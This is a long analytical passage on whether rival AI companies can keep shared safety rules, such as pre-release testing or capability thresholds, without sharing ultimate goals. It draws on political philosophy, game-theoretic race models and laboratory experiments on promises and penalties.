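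Leibo and colleagues reject an assumption that they find in much writing on AI safety and call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with a different one and still get a consistent geometry. They prefer a theory that treats disagreement as permanent, and they cite research suggesting that some disagreements survive more education and information. This research cannot refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions that no real debate has met, but it is still a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree.

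Leibo and colleagues borrow the image of a quilt with mismatched patches from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The stitches are conventions, laws and institutions, many of them backed by sanctions. People respect these for different reasons. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she thinks the procedure was fair. Segregationists obeyed orders to integrate American schools because the federal government enforced them. Others comply because they profit from the system or because they always have. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a society can work even when many of its members only behave as if they agreed with its rules. Similarly, a company that privately thinks a testing rule is absurd might follow it because its staff, customers and insurers expect it to.

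They are less optimistic about a shared goal of preventing catastrophe, the narrow purpose a capability threshold would depend on. They argue that turning a widely appealing slogan like "Prevent human extinction" into a plan requires deciding which sacrifices are acceptable in the meantime, which parts of human life have to survive and whose idea of a good future to follow. Many cultures rank some sacred values above survival. Parties that settle these disputes must still overcome their reluctance to start alone, and then prevent free riding.

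Critics might call this relativism, since a society could apparently adopt any norms it liked. Leibo and colleagues, who compare society to a quilt, reply that its strength depends on the stitching, whatever the pattern, and that people can study methods of settling conflict rigorously. They also accept that coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. This is a considerable concession, because it means the parties share more than a list of rules, whether they regard these norms as human inventions, as Leibo and colleagues do, or as moral truths, as Rawls left each citizen free to do.

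A harder worry to answer is that one party might become powerful enough to ignore the shared rules. Leibo and colleagues regard this as the fundamental risk, whether the power belongs to people or to AI systems. They want authority spread among many overlapping bodies so that nobody can gain overwhelming power. They describe what these bodies should achieve in more detail than how to build them, and they say little about what would stop a developer that already had a decisive lead. Their most persuasive examples, courts and legislatures, also depend on a state.

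### What states can teach rivals without a ruler

States have dealt with one another for centuries without a government above them, which makes them the nearest precedent for the developers. In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), Terry Nardin used Oakeshott's distinction between sharing rules and sharing a purpose to describe relations among states. He called the first practical association and the second purposive association. A military alliance is purposive, while states that only observe common customs and procedures form a practical association. Nardin argued that practical association comes first. States cannot found an alliance until they can make treaties, and treaty-making relies on rules about who may sign for a state and whether a signature binds it.

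Custom supplies many of those rules. Under the statute of the International Court of Justice, a custom counts as law if states generally follow it and accept it as obligatory. This acceptance separates law from habit. Presidents usually shake hands when they meet, for example, but states don't consider it a legal duty. Custom can also bind states that never signed a treaty containing the rule. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the court accepted that a treaty's rule can become custom within a short time if enough representative states adopt it, but found that the rule in dispute had not done so.

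A later argument holds that a civil association doesn't need an office to make its laws, because custom can supply them. Oakeshott separated a rule's authority from anyone's power to enforce it, so a custom could have authority simply because states recognise it as binding. The argument goes further than Oakeshott, who treated custom as law only on the presumption that a legislature could amend or reject it.

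Christian Reus-Smit, a scholar of international relations, argued against Nardin that every society of states in history began as a community with a common identity and experience. A defender of Nardin can answer that the shared values Reus-Smit found were limits on how states acted, not goals they pursued. This answer is hard to test because a defender could describe almost any shared value as a limit on conduct. If Reus-Smit is right, a common rule is more likely to succeed among American developers, whose researchers know one another, than between American and Chinese developers.

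Developers could also develop their own customs. Suppose every leading company published its test results before each release and thought that failing to do so needed an excuse. A newcomer would then face the same expectation without having signed anything. If the companies published only because customers liked it, they would have a habit rather than a rule, and rivals would find a failure to publish odd rather than protest it as a breach. But custom works best for dealings that recur in much the same form, such as receiving ambassadors, and each new AI model may differ from the last in ways that matter to the rule.

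### When the wording does not settle the case

A vague standard can work for years while the cases are easy. If developers promise to have "sufficient safeguards" before they release a dangerous model, a company with no safeguards has plainly broken the promise. But if a company's safeguards stop most misuse but not all, the word "sufficient" does not settle whether it may release the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oakeshott held that people can show that one answer to such a question is more convincing than another, but cannot prove it correct. OpenAI has also acknowledged that applying standards takes judgement.

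Parties who set aside a disagreement about a rule's purpose in order to sign it can face the same disagreement when they apply it, because they will naturally ask what the rule is for. If a park bans vehicles, a keeper who thinks the ban is meant to keep the air clean will admit an electric scooter, but a colleague who thinks it is meant to protect small children will turn the scooter away. Both can honestly claim to be following the rule.

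Rawls called agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence and decide what the principles require. His warning bears on a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes. Consensus theorists hold that people can justify a rule publicly only with reasons that everyone shares or has access to, while convergence theorists allow each person a different reason. People can sign a rule for different reasons, but those reasons may later lead them to interpret it differently.

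### One clause, two readings

Suppose a company called Northgate exists to prevent disasters caused by AI, and another called Fielding exists to put powerful technology into everyone's hands. Both have signed this clause: "No developer shall deploy a model with advanced hacking capabilities without sufficient safeguards against cyberattack."

Each company then builds a model that finds security flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital's staff could use it to find and repair the same flaws. Each model has a filter that refuses suspicious requests and, in tests, stops 97 attempts out of 100. The companies agree that if each attempt has an independent three per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. They also agree that criminals will have a comparable model from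 another source within six months.

Northgate thinks the clause is meant to keep hacking tools away from attackers. It considers the filter too weak for a public release, so it gives the model only to forty security teams it has vetted. Fielding thinks the clause is meant to leave the public able to withstand attacks. It thinks the best safeguard is a defender with a good tool in every clinic and water company, so it releases its model to everyone at once. Each company accuses the other of deploying a model without sufficient safeguards. Fielding's objection is that Northgate's forty customers can now look for flaws in the systems of people who don't yet have the model.

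More evidence could narrow this dispute. If both companies cared only about the number of successful attacks, they could in principle estimate which kind of release would lead to fewer. But Fielding would object to a company deciding who may defend themselves even if Northgate's list led to fewer attacks. Northgate would reply that Fielding was risking other people's safety for a principle. At that point, each company's reading of the clause depends on its ultimate goals, which the drafters had meant to leave out.

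Northgate and Fielding are both sincere, but a third company that wanted only sales could release its model to everyone and make the same argument as Fielding. Northgate could not tell from their conduct which of the two was sincere. It would have reason to suspect both of free riding and to wonder why it should keep restraining itself.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The drafters could replace "sufficient" with a number, for example by requiring that the filter stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts by independent testers before any public release. Northgate and Fielding might settle on such a figure by bargaining, without agreeing why it is right, and they could do so before either had a finished product at stake. But a company can tune its filter to the attempts that testers usually make, and a figure chosen for typed requests may mean little once AI agents work unsupervised for days. The number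 also does not address Fielding's concern about access, which would need a separate rule.

Alternatively, the companies could let a panel interpret the clause. Each ruling would make the next one easier to predict, and a company that thought the procedure fair might accept a ruling it disliked. The panel would still have to decide what the clause is for, and its answer would favour one company. Fielding could accept that if it expected to win some later cases, much as the losing party in Basu's account waits for the next election. It would probably leave if the panel always sided with Northgate. The panel would also have to work quickly, because a company could lose its lead while waiting two months for a ruling.

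The companies could also agree on aims that lie between the clause and their ultimate goals. One aim might be to reduce successful attacks on hospitals and utilities in the year after a release. Northgate would want this because such attacks can become disasters, and Fielding would want it because people have little control over their lives when the water is off. The companies would have to agree on who counts the attacks and how to tell whether a model caused them. Rawls recommended relying on common sense and uncontroversial science for agreements of this kind, but forecasts about new AI models often rest on neither. A second aim could address Fielding's other concern by requiring a decision within a week whenever a hospital or utility asks for access.

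Intermediate aims seem the most promising of these remedies, because they would give the drafters a reason to choose one number over another and the panel a reason to prefer one reading. But they are easy to get wrong. If the companies write only that AI should make the internet safer, they will have the kind of vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about. If they write a measurable aim, they may have to decide how many attacks on small clinics they would accept to prevent one on a power grid. They might well disagree about that ratio too, but they could bargain over it more easily than over what AI is for.

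## Game models of rivals under a common rule

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help predict whether companies like Northgate and Fielding would keep a rule they had both signed. Its models suit rivals without a common purpose because they require only each company's ranking of the possible outcomes, not the reasons for that ranking.

Suppose the two companies adopt a simpler rule than the hacking clause and agree to test every new model for three months before releasing it. The payoffs here are only illustrative. If both companies keep the rule, each earns 3. If only one breaks it by releasing early, that company earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both break it, neither gets ahead, customers trust both products less, and each earns 1.

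Northgate does better by breaking the rule whatever Fielding does. If Fielding keeps the rule, Northgate earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If Fielding breaks the rule, Northgate earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Fielding is in the same position, so both break the rule and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on what AI is for would not change the outcome unless it changed the payoffs.

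### When a breach hurts both companies

Now suppose each company also suffers a loss if either company breaks the rule. The table gives one company's payoffs when this loss is 0, 3 and 1.

| What happens | No shared loss | Shared loss of 3 | Shared loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It breaks, its rival keeps | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| It keeps, its rival breaks | 0 | −3 | −1 |
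| Both break the rule | 1 | −2 | 0 |

With a loss of 3, Northgate does better to keep the rule if Fielding keeps it, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If Fielding breaks the rule, Northgate still does better to break it too, because it gets −2 instead of −3. The companies are now in an assurance game, in which each prefers to keep the rule if it expects the other to keep it. The game is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

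If p is the probability that Fielding keeps the rule, Northgate's expected payoff is 3p − 3(1 − p) from keeping it and 2p − 2(1 − p) from breaking it. Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it when p is one half or more. So the pact can fail if each company thinks the other will probably cheat, even if both want it to succeed.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists five things that make a company more willing to cooperate: more trust in its rival, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating alone, and a larger loss when both cheat. The paper also points out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, while some remedies for a stag hunt are too weak for a prisoner's dilemma.

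The companies can count the loss of 3 for different reasons without changing the arithmetic. Northgate may fear that an untested model will kill people, perhaps everyone. Fielding may expect customers to abandon the whole industry after an accident, or a legislature to make every developer pay for the damage.

But suppose Fielding puts the loss at only 1. It then gets 4 by breaking the rule while Northgate keeps it. If Northgate breaks the rule, Fielding gets 0 by breaking it too and −1 by keeping it, so it breaks the rule in either case. Northgate still puts the loss at 3, but it can see what Fielding will do, so it also breaks the rule and gets −2 rather than −3. In this model, companies can disagree about why the harm matters and still keep the rule, but this disagreement about its size leads both to break it. With these payoffs, a company that is certain its rival will keep the rule will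 do the same only if it puts the loss at 2 or more. If it puts the loss at 5, a 25 per cent chance that its rival will keep the rule is enough. Askell and colleagues describe the same danger, in which a less cautious company sees little to lose by cheating and its cautious rivals, expecting this, become less willing to cooperate.

The grounds do matter when they affect who bears the loss. Suppose a court makes only a company that breaks the rule pay 3. If its rival keeps the rule, a company earns 3 by keeping it too and 2 by breaking it. If its rival breaks the rule, the company earns 0 by keeping it and −2 by breaking it. Each company therefore earns more by keeping the rule whatever its rival does, and neither needs to trust the other.

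Ultimate goals can also affect the result if a company fears what its rival would do with a lead. If Northgate's payoff fell by a further 2 whenever Fielding got ahead by cheating, Northgate would need to be 75 per cent sure that Fielding would keep the rule, rather than 50 per cent, before keeping it too.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is sensible, but it isn't evidence about real companies, whose payoffs outsiders can't see. Executives' statements provide a little evidence. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei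 said he would prefer that as well. These are the preferences of players in an assurance game such as the stag hunt, though an executive gives up nothing by stating them.

### How quickly a breach comes to light

Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, with no shared loss, but the companies face the same choice again with each new model. Each now has something to lose by cheating, because its rival can stop following the rule in later rounds. Suppose also that a breach becomes known after k rounds and that both companies then break the rule forever.

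How much this threat matters depends on the company's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. The number is lower for a company that is impatient or thinks the competition may soon end. A company that keeps the rule earns 3 in every round. A company that breaks it earns 5 for k rounds and 1 in every later round. If δ is the discount factor, keeping the rule is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and breaking it is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is therefore at least as good as breaking it when δᵏ is 0.5 or more.

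Companies might not want to punish forever, since they could be punishing an honest mistake. The last column of the table shows how many rounds of mutual rule-breaking are enough to deter cheating if both companies then go back to keeping the rule.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest discount factor that works with permanent punishment | Rounds of punishment needed at a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
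| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.84 | No length is enough |

At a discount factor of 0.8, finding breaches after three rounds rather than four is enough to save the rule, even if neither company becomes more patient or changes its goals. Finding them after one round also lets the companies forgive each other fairly soon. Embedded evaluators could speed up detection by noticing skipped tests before a finished product revealed them. But faster detection only makes it possible for the rule to hold, because both companies will still cheat if each expects the other to cheat from the start.

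### Races for a single prize

Many models of AI development have no later rounds in which to punish anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a single race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

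A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. If the maximum capability is 1, two teams with full enmity each choose 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If their enmity is halved, each chooses 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent at full enmity and 60 per cent at half.

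Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, not how far its goals differ from its rival's, so this result gives less support than it seems to for the view that rivals need common goals. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend agreeing on common aims as one way to reduce enmity. But two companies might both want to benefit humanity and still mind losing, because each is convinced that the other would botch it. A company devoted to scientific discovery, on the other hand, might not much mind if a company devoted to profit made the discoveries first. The model also gives the teams no rule to follow, so it shows how strong the temptation to cut corners can be, but not whether a rule could restrain it.

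One of their results appears to count against transparency. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk for two teams with full enmity rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because the leader cuts back on safety when it sees a rival close behind. In the repeated game, by contrast, transparency helps because the companies learn about each other's conduct and can respond to it. A verifier could try to share only information about conduct, for instance by confirming that a company had run its tests without revealing how well the model did. That would be harder for a rule about capabilities, because checking it means finding out what the model can do.

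*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race with several rounds and a final prize. In a single round, two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe companies earn 1 each, so caution has no advantage even when both companies choose it. The dilemma comes from the risk of losing everything, which builds up over the race. Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 each, while two that are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid that loss. Mutual caution is therefore better only if the risk is above about 13 per cent. A company that put the risk at 10 per cent would expect to gain nothing from a safety pact, while one that put it at 30 per cent would expect to gain a good deal.

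Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Evidence that a race was bad for every company involved would therefore not be enough to stop it. In their model, mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

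### Promises backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model of a race between two developers. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast in the main example, but it may end in a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has earned. The two developers belong to a population of 100, whose members tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

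In that example, developers choose safety without any pact when the chance of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Below about 33 per cent, cutting corners makes them better off as a group. The dilemma lies between those two levels, where they would all earn more by being careful but carelessness spreads.

Before each race, the two developers can promise to be safe, and the promise counts only if both make it. If a developer then breaks its promise, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. The other developer also loses speed if it does the punishing. A developer that never promised can cut corners without a penalty.

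When partners imposed the penalties, the most successful strategy in the lower part of the dilemma range was to promise to develop safely, keep the promise if the other developer had made it too, cut corners otherwise, and punish developers who broke their promise. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the promise and then broke it. Penalties from an institution gave similar results. Punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had promised to be safe, discouraged risk-taking even when the risk was low and the developers would have gained from taking it.

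That last result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, which lets the careful developers leave others outside the pact. If the disaster also ruined the careful developers, or the public, each developer outside the pact would be a danger to everyone in it. It is also unclear how one AI company could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation and using legal contracts, but a company about to win a very large prize might not care much about its reputation.

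### Pacing as a continuing choice

The models described so far treat safety as a yes-or-no choice or as a level that a team picks once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances steadily at less than their top speed. A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits becomes possible only when the leading company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. The companies care only about profit, so any restraint in the model doesn't depend on shared ideals. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier.

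The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. The danger of racing can be expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

- Below 0.5, the companies cannot keep up permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing away.
- Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
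- Above 1, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, the companies are in something very like an assurance game. In one example, with a disaster rate of 0.9, a company with a small lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down, lets its rival catch up and then races. Slowing down loses it only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep it racing if it is sure its rival will race.

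Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their progress until they deploy a model. A company that secretly races for four months, while safety research moves at half speed, gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. When racing is moderately dangerous, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is shorter than a certain cutoff. When the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay, and when it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

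Between those extremes, companies that see more danger can tolerate slower detection. The formula allows a detection delay about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6, given the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk once capability outruns safety. So persuading companies that the danger is real can partly replace inspection.

*Racing to Ruin* instead models companies that can never restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If the news arrives slowly enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain.

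Fudenberg and Koh also allow each company to suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, the companies always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. Better transparency can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a company that will soon hear of its rival's stop is tempted to wait and stop second. If detection becomes faster still, this problem disappears. A company's ultimate goal could matter even if nobody else needs to share it, because a company that describes its mission as building AGI, with no conditions, may look more like the kind that never stops.

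### More companies, disputed breaches and a final prize

Most of these models have two companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, but acknowledges that the real race may include many private companies and smaller states. The number of companies matters a great deal when one breach can hurt everyone. Suppose that in the assurance game a company loses 3 if any rival breaks the rule, and that it thinks each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping it. With six rivals, the chance that all of them keep the rule is about 53 per cent, so the company keeps it too. With seven, the chance falls to about 48 per cent and the company breaks the rule, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

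Newcomers make a pact harder to sustain. A company that breaks one loses the profits the pact protected, but a newcomer may not have any profits yet. Established companies also become easier to catch up with if they stop advancing their capabilities. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that companies will stop by a definite point extends to more than two companies if each can immediately see when the others stop, but it does not cover a company that enters after the rest have stopped.

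The models also mostly assume that everyone can recognise a breach. Askell and colleagues admit that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and that an unclear agreement may make it hard to say whether someone has broken it. Northgate and Fielding each sincerely believed that the other had broken the hacking clause. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that someone mistakes honest conduct for cheating, and the punishment is permanent, the pact has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty rounds. Shorter punishments would let it recover, but they deter cheating enough only if real breaches are detected quickly.

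The most serious omission in the simple repeated game may be that the race can end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race that has a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round from the fifth onwards, and gives a prize of 100 to the company that has made the most progress. With that chance of stopping, even a perfectly patient company would have a discount factor of only 0.8. Given the payoffs in the testing example, the threat of punishment would then fail if breaches took four rounds to discover, even without the final prize. A company that expected to win the race outright through a secret breach would expect no later round in which it could be punished. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could make a repeated game more like a one-off game.

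AI development may not have such an ending. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context in which companies work. Companies can also make winning less valuable by promising in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI widely, as a proposal called the Windfall Clause would have them do. A company that made this promise would gain less from cheating to win, provided it kept the promise afterwards.

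## Laboratory experiments on promises and penalties

Game models assume that each player finds and makes its best move. Economists can test this by having people play such a game and paying them according to how they play. If some groups can fine their members and otherwise identical groups can't, any difference in how they behave shows the effect of the fines. The subjects are mostly students playing anonymously for small sums, so the size of an effect among them is weak evidence of its size among companies.

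### Talk and penalties

In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner published *Covenants with and without a Sword*, whose title alludes to Hobbes's view that promises are only words unless someone has the power to enforce them. They doubted this. Fishers, herders and farmers who share an irrigation system often make their own rules, watch one another and punish those who break their word, without an outside authority. But such communities usually use both talk and punishment, so an observer can't tell which makes people follow the rules.

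Ostrom and colleagues tested communication and penalties both separately and together. Subjects shared a resource like a fishery, where one person's catch leaves less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Some groups could talk once, some could talk repeatedly, some could penalise one another repeatedly, and some talked once and then had repeated chances to penalise. The researchers concluded that people can govern themselves without an external enforcer.

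The setup with one conversation and repeated penalties most resembles a pact between AI companies, which sign a text once and then monitor each other for years. In the experiments, though, the experimenters had set up the penalties in advance.

### Joining a group that can punish

Companies can also refuse to join a pact that has penalties. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied a similar choice among 84 people, divided into populations of twelve, over 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose to join either a community whose members could reward and fine one another or one without rewards or fines.

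Each subject then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into their community's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the first community could spend on rewards or fines. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from its target.

Suppose all twelve subjects are in the community with fines. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 52 tokens. Someone who contributes nothing while the other eleven contribute everything ends with about 69. The others can wipe out that gain by spending six tokens on fines, for example if six of them spend one token each.

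In the first round only 37 per cent of subjects chose the community with fines, but in the last round 93 per cent did. Its members were then contributing an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, against 3.2 in the other community. Before the fifth round they earned less than people in the other community, 36.7 tokens a round against 42.6, but later they earned more, 47.1 against 41.4.

Because subjects chose their own community, some of the gap in contributions may reflect who joined rather than the effect of the fines. This is less of a concern towards the end, when almost everyone had moved to the community with fines, including people who had avoided it at first.

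The original experiment had only seven groups. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of subjects ended up in the community with fines, and in both Oxford and Warsaw that community's higher earnings in the last round could have been due to chance. In all seven cities, however, its members contributed far more in that round than members of the community without fines. Only 16 to 30 per cent of high contributors, depending on the city, punished others.

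So people who distrust a rule with penalties may accept it once they see its benefits. This was easier in the game than it would be for AI companies, for two reasons. Members of the community with fines could recover from a few bad rounds, whereas a developer might lose its lead in that time. And because each community had its own pot, people who stayed outside could not hurt those inside. The same is largely true of a testing rule that earns its signatories the trust of customers, but under a capability threshold, developers that don't sign could hurt those that do.

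### Members with different stakes

Gürerk's subjects all had the same money and the same share in the pot. AI companies differ in both, so they may disagree about how much each owes. In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) studied this with 210 subjects in Amsterdam.

The subjects played in groups of three for ten rounds. Each usually had 20 points, and each member got half a point for every point in the pot. In some groups one member had 40 points, and in others one member got three quarters of a point for every point in the pot. Half the treatments allowed fines, and the member imposing a fine again gave up one point for every three taken away. The table gives the average contribution per round.

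| Type of group | Member | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members alike | Everyone | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One has 40 points but may give only 20 | Richer member | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| | Others | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| One has 40 points and may give them all | Richer member | 9.1 | 28.3 |
| | Others | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| One gains more from the pot | Member who gains more | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| | Others | 8.6 | 12.2 |

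Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who were not in the experiment what each group member ought to give. For groups whose members were alike, 59 per cent said that everyone should give everything. This widely held idea of fairness had very little effect by itself, since subjects in such groups without fines gave only 2.2 points on average over the last five rounds.

With fines, about 40 per cent of groups reached full contributions in at least half the rounds, and this share was similar across all four types of group. Reuben and Riedl then used the pattern of fines to estimate which rule the remaining groups were enforcing. In groups with one richer member, rich and poor members enforced the same rule. If the richer member could give only 20 points, both demanded equal contributions, although this left her much better off than the others. If she could give all 40, both expected her to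 give roughly twice as much as the others.

When one member gained more from the pot than the others, each side used fines to enforce the rule that favored it. The members who gained less fined her as if she owed twice what they gave, while she fined them as if everyone owed the same. If everyone gives 10 points, she ends the round with 32.5 and the others with 25 each. If she gives 20 and they give 10, all three end with 30. This result is somewhat fragile, because the disagreement largely disappears when the estimates include the groups that reached full contributions.

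This suggests that AI companies may find unequal wealth easier to handle than unequal benefit. Meta could probably accept that it should pay for more testing than a start-up. It would be harder to settle what a company owes if it gains far more than its rivals from public trust in AI, and harder still if nobody can measure the difference. In the experiment, everyone could see exactly what each member gained.

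The groups also disagreed only about shares. Every subject wanted more points, and nobody thought the pot itself was a mistake. Fielding, the imaginary company that wants powerful technology in everyone's hands, believes withholding a useful model wrongs the people who need it. A fine might make Fielding comply or convince it that its rivals were using the rule to impose their own purpose. To find out which, experimenters would have to recruit people with opposed convictions and ask them to pay for something some of them thought wrong.

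Contributions rose with fines, but Reuben and Riedl found no significant gain in earnings over the whole game, because subjects spent points on fining others and lost points when fined. Earnings rose from round to round with fines and fell without them, so fines might have increased total earnings in a longer game.

### A danger whose onset nobody knows

Companies that agree on a capability threshold want to avoid a disaster without knowing exactly where it begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, designed a game that poses this problem. Their subjects, 400 students in Magdeburg, played once in groups of ten and weren't told that the game was about climate change.

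Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten members €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. In some treatments the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, or both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain amounts after everyone had contributed.

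| What students knew beforehand | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledged by a group | Average contributed by a group | Students who gave less than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 2% |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 | 2% |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 82% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 | 75% |

Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others and gave about half as much. The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and everyone gives 15 chips, each student spends €6. Anyone who gives less saves at most €6 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, so she has no reason to cheat if she expects the others to give their share. Among the groups that knew both amounts, two failed, each because one student gave far less than promised.

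When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip. With the usual €0.05, she gets back €0.20 for a chip that may cost her €1. The ten students together get back €2, so they would all be better off if everyone bought every chip. They again face a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone wants to avoid the disaster and knows how bad it would be.

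This casts some doubt on the hope that a common fear can replace a common purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they fear losing control of AI, but neither can say at what level of capability that would happen. If they respond as the students did, they will make generous promises and then do less than they promised, each reasoning that its own restraint probably won't be what averts the disaster.

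Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but this result may not apply to companies that disagree about how bad a disaster would be. The students all faced the same range of possible losses, and even the smallest was well above the €6 that each had to spend. The experiment doesn't cover a pact in which one member thinks the loss is smaller than the cost of preventing it. It also can't show how much the pledges helped, since every group made them.

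Better knowledge of the threshold could help even if it is imperfect. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that groups succeed when the uncertainty is small and fail once it passes a certain point. The results strongly supported it. With the stakes of the first experiment, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips, compared with 100 in that experiment. So research that slightly narrowed the range where AI capabilities could become dangerous might change nothing, while further narrowing might suddenly make a pact workable. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes evidence that people cooperate more when they face even an uncertain threshold than when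 they face none.

Barrett and Dannenberg advise changing the incentives rather than relying on fear. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to. For AI developers, the equivalent of trade might be access to computing power or a market.

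### Simulated AI races

None of these four experiments was about AI, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in pairs as rival companies in a race with a final prize, the payoffs of which were used as an example earlier. Its analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Only players who won or tied risked losing everything, and that risk rose with their share of unsafe rounds to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

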